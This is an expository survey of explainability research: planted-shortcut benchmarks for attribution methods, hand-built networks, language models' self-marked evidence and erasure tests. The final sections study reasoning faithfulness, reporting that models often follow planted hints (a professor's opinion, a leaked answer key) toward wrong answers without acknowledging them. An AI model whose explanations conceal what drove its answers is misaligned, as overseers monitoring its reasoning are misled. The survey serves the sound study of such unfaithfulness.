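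Zhou and colleagues planted a shortcut in beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to use the articles and was over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than they would have received if attention were spread evenly. An LSTM passes information along the text, so it may pick up the effect of an article at a later word. That would explain the result, but it wouldn't make the attention weights any more useful for finding the shortcut.

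In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review depended on the label. In the other half, every article was the same randomly chosen word. When the informative articles came first, one trained model placed almost all its attention on them, and that run alone would have made attention look reliable. Over 11 training runs, however, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. This is a reason for some caution about the Bastings results, each of which comes from a single run.

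Two-part models, which have a selector and a predictor, did better. In the first experiment, they picked out the articles almost perfectly. In the second, they still selected almost nothing but articles, but one version missed some of the informative ones and selected uninformative ones instead, which would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that both halves of the review mattered.

A model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive reviews end in "7/10" and negative ones have no rating, a classifier can predict "negative" from the missing rating, and a heat map has no word to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the importance assigned to every place where a cue could have appeared. In their tests on bird photographs, where the cues included watermarks and blurring, attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

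### Letting the task supply the evidence

In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) turn a collection of questions about short passages into a yes/no task without inserting any text. The model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. If it does, the sentence with the answer is the evidence. For "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?", the evidence is the sentence that mentions an attack in 1185. The whole sentence counts, not only the answer, because a model might recognise "the capital of France is" as a sign that an answer follows, without relying on "Paris" itself.

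Rychener and colleagues test explanations only where the model correctly predicts yes. On the main dataset, the gradient method gave its highest score to the answer sentence 91% of the time for one model and 75% for another. LIME, using 100 altered copies of each text, did so 70% and 58% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. LIME normally uses thousands of copies, which the researchers did not have the resources to run, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

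The claim that a model should use the answer sentence is arguably still a human judgement. Rychener and colleagues respond that deleting the sentence makes the question unanswerable, so the prediction has to change. That is true of a model that does the task correctly, but another model might answer yes whenever a passage shares enough words with the question. They therefore checked their two models by erasure. Across the datasets, comprehensiveness for the answer sentence was 0.54 to 0.73 and sufficiency was 0.03 to 0.18, which is good evidence that the sentence mattered. But the benchmark then depends on erasure, the kind of test that planted evidence was supposed to replace.

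### Does accuracy show that the model used every planted token?

The argument behind the Bastings protocol has four steps:

1. In the synthetic test set, only the planted tokens predict the label.
2. The model predicts the label almost perfectly.
3. So the model uses the planted tokens.
4. So a faithful explanation ranks all of them at the top.

The experimenters make the first step true by choosing the labels at random, and they measure the second. The third step follows if it means that the model uses at least one planted token in most texts, but the fourth requires more than that.

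With the ordered pair, a classifier can predict the label from the first invented token alone. If that token is "#1", the label is 1. Bastings and colleagues note that the first token "gives away" the label. A classifier that works this way scores 100% on the synthetic test set, but a faithful explanation of it marks only one token and would have a precision of about 0.5, while an unfaithful explanation that marked both tokens would score 1. The token in context has the same weakness, because the third token is present in every synthetic test text and a classifier can ignore it there.

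A classifier that always followed the first invented token would mislabel many of the real training texts that contain a lone token, so training encourages it to look for the second. But neither check measures whether it learned to. A third check could do so by inserting a lone "#1" into ordinary reviews and testing whether the classifier still labels them by their content.

The published scores suggest that the second token had some effect. A token with no influence on the output has a gradient of zero, yet gradient-times-input usually ranked both tokens of the pair highest on the LSTM, and the gradient norm did so on BERT. The second token's effect may still have been very small, because the ordinary words it outranked may have had almost none. The single-token results don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that gradient-times-input is a poor guide to what BERT relies on.

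Ordinary words in the review could also have contributed to the model's predictions. A random label matches the review's own sentiment about half the time, and in those cases both "#1" and "wonderful" support "positive". Bastings and colleagues reran the tests with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so this redundancy does not explain the low scores.

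Zhou and colleagues set a less demanding test, which attention still failed. Since a model may need only one article out of many, they require only that the importance fall on articles and not on other words.

### Does knowing the data reveal the mechanism?

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to inferring what a model uses from the design of its training data. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A network that tells squares from circles may use the whole square, its straight sides, or only its corners.

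They demonstrate this with two training images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other has circles in similar places. The trained network classified both images correctly. When they showed it each object separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but did no better than chance on the central ones. An experimenter who treated both objects as planted evidence would have penalised a faithful explanation for leaving out the central object.

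This objection applies only partly to label reassignment. The limit on accuracy is a mathematical fact about the data, so a model that exceeds it must be using something in the altered region, whatever its mechanism. But we can't tell from the data which parts of the region it uses. The same distinction applies to a recent image benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), which places circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds. The backgrounds are unrelated to the shapes, and the networks are about 99% accurate, so an explanation that marks the background is almost certainly wrong. But the benchmark gives full marks only for highlighting the entire shape, which would be wrong for a network that uses only the corners.

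Zhang and colleagues' solution is to build the network by hand as well as the data. Their main task is to say which of several colours covers the most pixels. To recognise a number, they use ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. For whole numbers, the formula

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting above(x, 5) from above(x, 4) gives 1 only when x is exactly 5. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a further unit outputs 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every coloured pixel therefore counts, and all count equally, because the experimenters set the weights that way.

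Integrated gradients failed the test when it started from a black image, as it usually does, but passed when it started from the true background, a very dark grey. The starting point also mattered in the Bastings tests on BERT. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported an answer with those that counted against it. Zhang and colleagues consider failures informative but treat a pass as weak evidence, since a method that works on one simple network may not work on others.

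Hand-built networks can also check the scores used to evaluate attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues made one network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another in which unfamiliar colours scramble the counts, much as strange inputs might confuse a trained network. They ranked attribution methods by an erasure-style score that restores pixels in order of importance. The correlation between this ranking and the true one was 0.42 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. For a score that deletes pixels, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The experimenters knew that unfamiliar inputs caused these drops, which nobody can know for certain with BERT.

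In a similar earlier study on sequences of letters, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand. Two of them detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One counts letters, and the other moves between a fixed set of states. Both are always right, but all five attribution methods that Hao tested produced wrong heat maps for the hand-built networks.

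Complete knowledge of the weights still doesn't settle what a heat map should show when the evidence is redundant. For the string "aacb", Hao expects a heat map to mark both "a"s and the "b". But either "a" would be enough, like either rock in the bottle example, so a method that measures the effect of deletion is right to give each "a" a low score.

Hand-built networks are also unlike trained ones. Zhang and colleagues did not cover transformers, the design behind BERT and today's language models. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into transformers that carry them out, but warns that results on compiled models may not hold for real ones, which are always more complex. Later collections try to provide more realistic transformers than Tracr's, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one with 86 programs. The more an experimenter controls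 the mechanism, the less the model seems to resemble those that people use.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Developers want to find shortcuts that nobody planted, and a planted token like "#1" differs from a real rating like "7/10" in ways that could matter. The token has no meaning outside the experiment, predicts the label perfectly, and appears at random, whereas real ratings tend to come with words like "wonderful".

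Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied that last difference with synthetic tables. As they made the features more correlated, most explanation methods became less accurate, and LIME lost up to about 90% of its score. If text behaves similarly, tests with independent planted tokens will make methods look better than they are on natural cues. In the researchers' simulation of a real wine-quality dataset, MAPLE ranked first of seven methods on a retraining score but did little better than random on a score based on each feature's effect. They say there is "almost certainly a gap" between their synthetic data and real data.

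Making planted cues more natural makes the correct attribution less certain. With label reassignment at r = 0.5, all the importance belongs to the planted cue. At r = 0.8, the original content is also informative, and a nearly perfect classifier may use some of it. The planted cue's correct share could then be anywhere from 70% to 100% under the usual rule for sharing credit, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. An explanation that gives the cue 75% might be exactly right or as much as 25 percentage points too low.

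The existing results give little reason to expect rankings of methods to transfer. The rankings changed between BERT and the LSTM, and between one-token and two-token cues, even though every cue was planted. The results from QUACKIE, which uses natural evidence, may also conflict with those from planted cues. Its most successful method sums the numbers in each token's gradient. Unless the method discards their signs first, it ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, which did so badly on BERT's planted tokens. The comparison isn't clean, because the two tests use different models and QUACKIE scores whole sentences, but a developer might choose a different method depending on which test they trusted.

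An invented token might also receive a high score because it is strange, whether or not the model has learned its meaning. Bastings and colleagues' protocol includes a model trained without the shortcut, so one could check this by putting "#1" into a review, applying the attribution method to that model, and seeing whether the token still ranks first.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest use of planted evidence, as a dry run. Before explaining a real model, a developer trains a similar one that must use a known cue and checks whether the planned explanation method finds it. A developer worried that a classifier relies on ratings in reviews would plant ratings in reviews of the usual length and train the same type of classifier on them. The developer then doesn't have to rely on a general ranking of methods. A method that fails the dry run is a poor choice for the real search. The dry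 run doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of, which developers most need explanations to reveal.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) is similarly cautious about a related problem, tracing a model's behaviour to the data that taught it. The training data are synthetic, so the origin of every training task is recorded. The paper uses this record only to show where tasks came from, and separately measures the effect of removing some tasks and retraining the model.

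### Planting evidence in a prompt

Large language models often learn a task from examples in the prompt, so an experimenter can plant evidence there without training the model on a shortcut. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which nearly every example fits two rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. One other example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so "i" should become "iii". An explanation of that answer should point to the "vvv" example.

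This design deals with the problem of the ordered pair, because no other example in the prompt can replace the decisive one. The correct rule also varies from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot memorise it. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on such tasks to make sure the models could use the clue. They tested only explanations of correct answers, and they report that fine-tuning made little difference to their overall conclusions.

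Erasing one example at a time worked best, which Ye and colleagues call somewhat obvious because they designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the other attribution methods, the gradient norm often beat integrated gradients, as it had on BERT. But no method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models.

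Research on attribution in language models generally does not use such tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods with deletion scores, including comprehensiveness. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces tokens with zero vectors in models of up to 32 billion parameters, although zero vectors were one of the more damaging ways to remove words from BERT's input. Prompts with a single decisive example would be easy to add to either evaluation.

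Tasks with planted evidence can also be used to check explanations that a model gives in words, which a classifier cannot produce. Ye and colleagues asked the models which example had been the most informative. This worked better on the larger models, where the gradient methods were weakest.

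## When a language model marks its own evidence

Researchers need an attribution method to find out which words a classifier used, but anyone can ask a language model that follows instructions. For example, after a model classifies "A slow start but a wonderful, moving finish. 7/10", a user can ask which words decided the answer. If the model replies "wonderful, moving", it has given an extractive self-explanation, an account of its own output made of words copied from the input.

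A language model's explanations of its own verdicts take little time to produce. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), LIME took about 20 minutes to explain ChatGPT's verdict on one short film review, while ChatGPT gave its own explanation in the same reply as the verdict. These self-explanations also have the same form as human rationales, so researchers can compute the same agreement scores for them.

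### Why a match with people means less here

A gradient method contains no information about what people cite as reasons, but a language model contains a great deal. This suggests the following argument:

1. A language model learns from text in which people give reasons for their judgements, and its developers then train it further towards replies that people like.
2. It can therefore predict which words of a review a person would cite for a given label.
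3. That prediction requires only the review and the label, not the calculation that produced the model's answer.
4. So the model's marks will tend to match human rationales even when it answered for other reasons.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports the middle steps. Three small language models were given the correct label for pairs of sentences from e-SNLI and asked for the words that explained it. When the models classified the pairs themselves, they were right 31% to 38% of the time, close to chance for three labels. Yet the words they chose matched the human rationales with an F1 of 40 to 46 out of 100, compared with 27 for random words. For most pairs, then, the models marked human-like evidence for an answer they would not have given. Gradients computed for the correct label also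 matched the human rationales better than random words did, so agreement with people is weak evidence that any method shows what a model relies on.

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the importance of every word in 100 review sentences. The sentences averaged 18 words, but when ChatGPT explained before answering, it used fewer than three different scores per sentence, mostly round ones such as 0.5. When the prompt included worked examples with less round scores, ChatGPT copied them, giving "the" the same 0.033 it had in one of the examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mimicking explanations people had provided, when it should have been describing its own reasoning.

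When a model is good at imitating human rationales, its marks are most informative when they differ from what a person would mark. In the film review example, suppose again that the model is equally likely to have relied on the adjectives or on the rating. It marks the adjectives 95% of the time when it relied on them and 85% when it relied on the rating. Seeing the adjectives marked raises the probability that it relied on them from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%. But if the model marks "7/10", the probability that it relied on the rating rises from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds for any good imitator.

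A model's marks may still be connected to its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process behind their outputs. But Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a model could in principle simulate its own classification. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens.

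### When the model really does use what people would cite

A model might use the same evidence as people and also report it accurately. The table compares that model with three others on the film review.

| What decided the answer | How the model chooses its marks | Marks | Agreement score | Does erasing the marks matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | By what decided the answer | "wonderful, moving" | 1 | Yes |
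| Adjectives | By what people would cite | "wonderful, moving" | 1 | Yes |
| Rating | By what people would cite | "wonderful, moving" | 1 | No |
| Rating | By what decided the answer | "7/10" | 0 | Yes |

The agreement score cannot distinguish the accurate reporter that relies on the adjectives from the two imitators, because all three score 1. Erasure exposes the imitator that relies on the rating, but not the one that relies on the adjectives. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model will pass their erasure test without any knowledge of itself if it reproduces human behaviour well enough in both its answers and its explanations.

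For this one review, the imitator's marks correctly show what the answer depended on. They would be wrong on the next review if the model relied on something that people would not cite. A test of whether a model can report its own evidence therefore has to include such cases, for example by planting a shortcut.

### Comparing self-marked words with human rationales

The most detailed comparison is Brandl and Eberle (2024), *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. It covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) and three tasks. In the first, the models classify sentences from film reviews, some translated into Danish and Italian. In the second, they decide whether a news article contains evidence of a given sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. In the third, they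 judge claims about climate change against five statements from Wikipedia. For the climate task, three annotators marked new rationales for 104 claims.

For the reviews and articles, the researchers first asked each model for the answer. If it was correct, they then asked for the words or passages "that show evidence for" it. For the climate claims, the models marked the evidence before giving an overall verdict. The table gives the range over the four models. Macro F1 measures how well the models did the task, counting every label equally, and kappa measures agreement with people.

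| Texts | Macro F1 on the task | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Film reviews, Danish and Italian | 0.84–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| Articles, excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Articles, physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Articles, abusive working and living conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
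| Articles, abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate statements | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few obvious words indicate the answer. Articles about overtime contain "hours" and "days", while the evidence that an employer exploited someone's vulnerability is more diffuse. The figures for the climate statements are low, but less so relative to the annotators' agreement with each other, which was only 0.36. Gemma 3 had the lowest average score of the four models on the forced-labour task, yet the evidence it cited was among the closest to the human rationales, as one would expect if citing evidence and reaching the answer are partly separate skills.

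The follow-up also asks for evidence for the label, much as the annotators' instructions did, rather than for the words that decided the model's answer. A model could follow this instruction correctly by ignoring its own reasoning and answering as an annotator would. Asking about the model itself may not help much, however. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 what "you" would answer, asked what "a human" would answer, and tried a neutral wording, and the choice of wording had little effect on how faithful its explanations were.

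### What happened when they masked the marks

Brandl and Eberle then masked words in the reviews and articles and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell relative to the alternative. They compared the self-marked words with human rationales and with two attribution methods, gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

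People and models had marked words without ranking them, so the researchers ordered the words with a greedy search. At each step, the search masked the marked words that lowered the probability most, one at a time in the reviews and three at a time in the articles.

Masking the self-marked words caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text, and overall these words were at least as faithful as the human rationales. LRP did better than gradient-times-input, but neither found the first few words that mattered as well as the model's own marking did. The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens every text. The network may well need that marker, but a reader learns nothing about the article from it.

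The comparison between models and people is reasonably fair, because both sets of marks went through the same search. But a longer set gives the search more to choose from, and the prompt for the news articles didn't limit how much a model could mark. The comparison with attribution methods is less fair, because those methods ranked the words themselves, while the search ordered the self-marked words to score as well as possible on the test. When the researchers masked the self-marked words in random order, the effect was weaker and the steep early fall disappeared. The models therefore marked some words that strongly affected the answer, but the search identified which ones those were.

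Masking also has its usual drawback of making the text unfamiliar to the model. In the long articles, the probability fell sharply and then partly recovered as more words were masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of other evidence, which would make it hard to attribute the fall to the masked words alone.

The experiment also covers only correct answers, where the human rationale and the model's explanation support the same label. Wrong answers may be harder to explain. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It found that self-explanations were sometimes less faithful when the model was wrong, and that attribution methods were substantially more reliable overall but required much more computation. The film-review sentences are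 probably in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle cannot rule out that some human rationales are too.

A model could do as well as people on this test by imitating them. Masking the words that human annotators marked lowered the models' confidence, even though the annotators knew nothing about the models. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found the same on food recall notices, where human-marked and self-marked words were both among the most faithful. On film reviews, the self-marked words correlated to varying degrees with human rationales but not with any of three methods based on gradients or attention. The paper concludes that self-explanations are faithful because they mimic human judgement. If so, they should be least reliable when a model uses a shortcut.

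### A contrary result

Fayyaz and colleagues found the opposite ranking after fine-tuning their three models on each task. They masked the same number of words as people had marked and counted how often the models' answers changed. The table gives the percentages for e-SNLI.

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-marked | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Gradient-times-input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
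| Human rationale | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Every word | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the models, the self-marked words mattered less than random ones. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, both gradient-times-input and the human rationales beat the self-marked words. Part of the shortfall may come from models following instructions poorly, since fewer words are masked when a model lists too few words or words that aren't in the text.

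Fine-tuning may explain much of the conflict with Brandl and Eberle, because it trained the models to classify but not to explain their answers. As accuracy on e-SNLI rose, gradient-times-input agreed more closely with people for all three models, while the words the models marked themselves agreed less closely. This fits the view that a model's marks do not automatically change when the way it reaches its answers changes, although fine-tuning on one narrow task can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions.

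The test hardly worked on this dataset for models that had not been fine-tuned. Masking every word in a sentence pair never changed the answer of Mistral or Llama 2, so no explanation could have passed, not even a correct statement that the input made no difference. Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs, whatever they contained.

### Erasing words in a conversation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require the probability of each label, which many commercial models do not provide. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the size and secrecy of these models make gradient methods almost impossible to use. Without label probabilities, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number. When ChatGPT explained before answering, deleting a single word left the stated confidence unchanged for 83% of words. For one positive review, it fell only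 from 0.90 to 0.80 when all that remained was "One of the, movies." Because the stated confidence changed so little, the test could not distinguish ChatGPT's explanations from those of LIME or leave-one-out.

Madsen and colleagues test a model's explanation without using probabilities. They replace the words the model lists as evidence with "[REDACTED]", tell the model that the text may contain redactions, and let it answer "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. They run the check in a new conversation so that the earlier exchange cannot influence it. Llama 2's accuracy was nearly the same with and without the note about redactions.

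The results varied by model and task. The largest Llama 2 model listed its evidence faithfully for a simple puzzle about where people are and for a task like e-SNLI, but not for film reviews. The much smaller Mistral did far better on those reviews. A pass-or-fail test is also strict on repetitive texts, because one phrase of praise that the model didn't list can be enough for it to answer.

Models do not always treat a redaction marker as missing text. Randl and colleagues masked every word and asked models to classify the result. Llama 3, given hash signs in place of words, responded that the text was missing for 83% of the food-recall notices but only 19% of the film reviews. The larger of two Gemma models, given its "unknown word" token, assigned 92% of the blank notices to "foreign bodies", and the smaller one assigned all of them to "biological" hazards. If the smaller model had already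 labelled a notice biological, masking every word would therefore not change the label, however good the explanation. Running the blank text first, as Carton and colleagues' null difference requires, would reveal such defaults.

The order of the questions also matters. ChatGPT classified 92% of Huang and colleagues' sentences correctly when not asked for an explanation, 88% when it answered and then explained, and 85% when it explained first. The gap between the two orders is only three of the 100 sentences. But each prompt in effect creates a different model, so an explanation obtained with one prompt may not apply to answers given with another. Marks made first become part of the text from which the model produces its answer, and may influence it. When the answer comes first, it is already in the text, and the model can select words that support it.

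Asking for the marks in a separate follow-up, as Brandl and Eberle did for the reviews and articles, at least doesn't change the original answer. To test whether the marks depend only on the stated label, an evaluator could insert the opposite answer into the conversation and ask the same question. If the model then marks "slow start" as readily as it had marked "wonderful, moving", it is justifying whatever label appears in the conversation.

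### Training models to report what mattered

Erasure can find words that affect a model's answer more than the words the model marks as important. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two models built on Llama 2 for the single most important word in a text. Masking that word changed the answer in 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and task. On a sample of tweets, masking the smaller model's choice changed the answer 12% of the time, compared with 34% for the word that leave-one-out ranked highest. The model therefore missed many influential words, though masking even the highest-ranked word usually left the answer unchanged.

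Training on the words that leave-one-out selected raised the success rate in five of six combinations of model and task. This result is partly circular, because the training and the test both mask single words. But the models also got better at other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting a text to reverse the answer, which suggests that they learned more than a list of words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly trains models to predict whether removing part of the input would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

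Evidence on recent commercial models concerns whole pieces of information rather than single words. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven such models questions with a user's suggested answer and required a final line naming any supplied information the answer relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats. Removing the suggestion leaves an ordinary question, so this test largely avoids the problem of strange inputs.

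Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of them, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, is therefore (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. This is the highest score of the eleven models, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

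Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The trained models' reports often distinguished answers taken from the user from answers the models would have given anyway, a distinction a reader cannot make by checking whether the answer matches the suggestion. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources, such as retrieved passages, less accurate.

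A model can get better at reporting what it relies on without consulting its own workings. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models on several questions about their own behaviour, including which part of a prompt would most affect the output if removed. Current models did better than a simple rule based on their usual behaviour, but were far from perfect. Training improved the overall scores of three families of open models. However, the researchers conclude from experiments across different models that these gains are not clear evidence of privileged access. A model may learn how language models in general respond to a prompt and apply that to itself.

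The same comparison would work for marked words. Suppose a second model, shown only the review and the answer, picks words whose removal affects the first model just as much. Then the first model's marks reveal nothing an outsider could not have guessed.

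## Testing what a model says about its own reasons

A language model that called the film review positive might explain, "The critic thought the ending made up for the slow start." This explanation doesn't mark any words in the review, so there are no marked words to erase. It could still be wrong about why the model called the review positive, because the model may have used only "7/10".

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

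Researchers can run the erasure test in reverse. They add something to the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the addition. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models this way in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserting single adjectives and adverbs.

In one of their e-SNLI sentence pairs, a teacher wants her class to enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed a large Qwen model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation used the word. In another pair, a person enters a building. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the same model went from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment", but its explanation did not mention the colour.

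An earlier version of this test used only the insertions that changed the answer, and its score was the share of these that the explanations mentioned. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use every insertion, and correlate whether it changed the answer with whether the explanation mentioned it. They call this test Phi-CCT, after the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

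Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

phi = (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732 = 0.58

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned an insertion exactly when it changed the answer. A model that mentioned three quarters of the insertions at random would, on average, mention 15 of the 20 that mattered, just like the model in the table. But it would also mention 60 of the other 80, so the top of the fraction would be 15 × 20 − 5 × 60 = 0. Mentioning everything earns no credit either. Both cells in the "not mentioned" column would be empty, which makes the top of the fraction 0. (The bottom is 0 too, so strictly the correlation is undefined.)

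The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer. The model in the table mentions 75% of the insertions that change its answer and 12.5% of those that don't. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the large Qwen model's answer. At that rate, the same two percentages would give a phi of only 0.22. Unnecessary mentions would far outnumber useful ones, so the score favours models that write short explanations.

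Siegel and colleagues propose a second score to correct for this. They ask each model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well the explanations' mentions distinguish influential insertions from the rest, regardless of how common each kind is. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family on both this score and Phi-CCT. But the tasks were common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people want to hear. Siegel and colleagues warn that good results on these tasks may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the real reason.

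The test detects mentions by crude word matching, so an explanation that included "The colour greyish is irrelevant here" would count as mentioning the colour's influence, even though that sentence denies it.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

To test the reasoning that models write before they answer, researchers often add a hint that points to a particular answer. They then select the cases in which the model switches to that answer and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues ran a much-cited test of this kind in 2025. According to Young's account in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

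Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One hint reported the opinion of a Stanford professor, another was a fake answer key, and a third told the model that it had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. The five types written as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for the hint about an earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for one that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%).

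DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its score in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even within Young's own data, the results depended on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases. A keyword search, with a panel of three other models for unclear cases, found it in 82.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the keyword method in 97.3%. Reasoning such as "The professor says B, but let me work it out", followed by an argument for B, passes a keyword search but may not satisfy a stricter judge. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

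Most of the acknowledgements were also in the reasoning text, which users might not see. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint again.

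Hint tests count only the hints that worked, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100%, even if it also claimed to have used hints that had made no difference. Phi-CCT was designed to remove this weakness. Hint tests also need a planted hint, which most real questions don't have. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were not entirely faithful.

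### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a network, so they would call many of these explanations incomplete rather than unfaithful.

One study tested three small models with three types of hint. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. But replacing those texts with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

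This shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but text can influence an answer without describing where the answer came from. Suppose a model reads the professor's opinion, builds an argument for it, and then relies on that argument. Removing the argument may well change the answer, but someone reading the argument would not learn that the model started from the professor's opinion.

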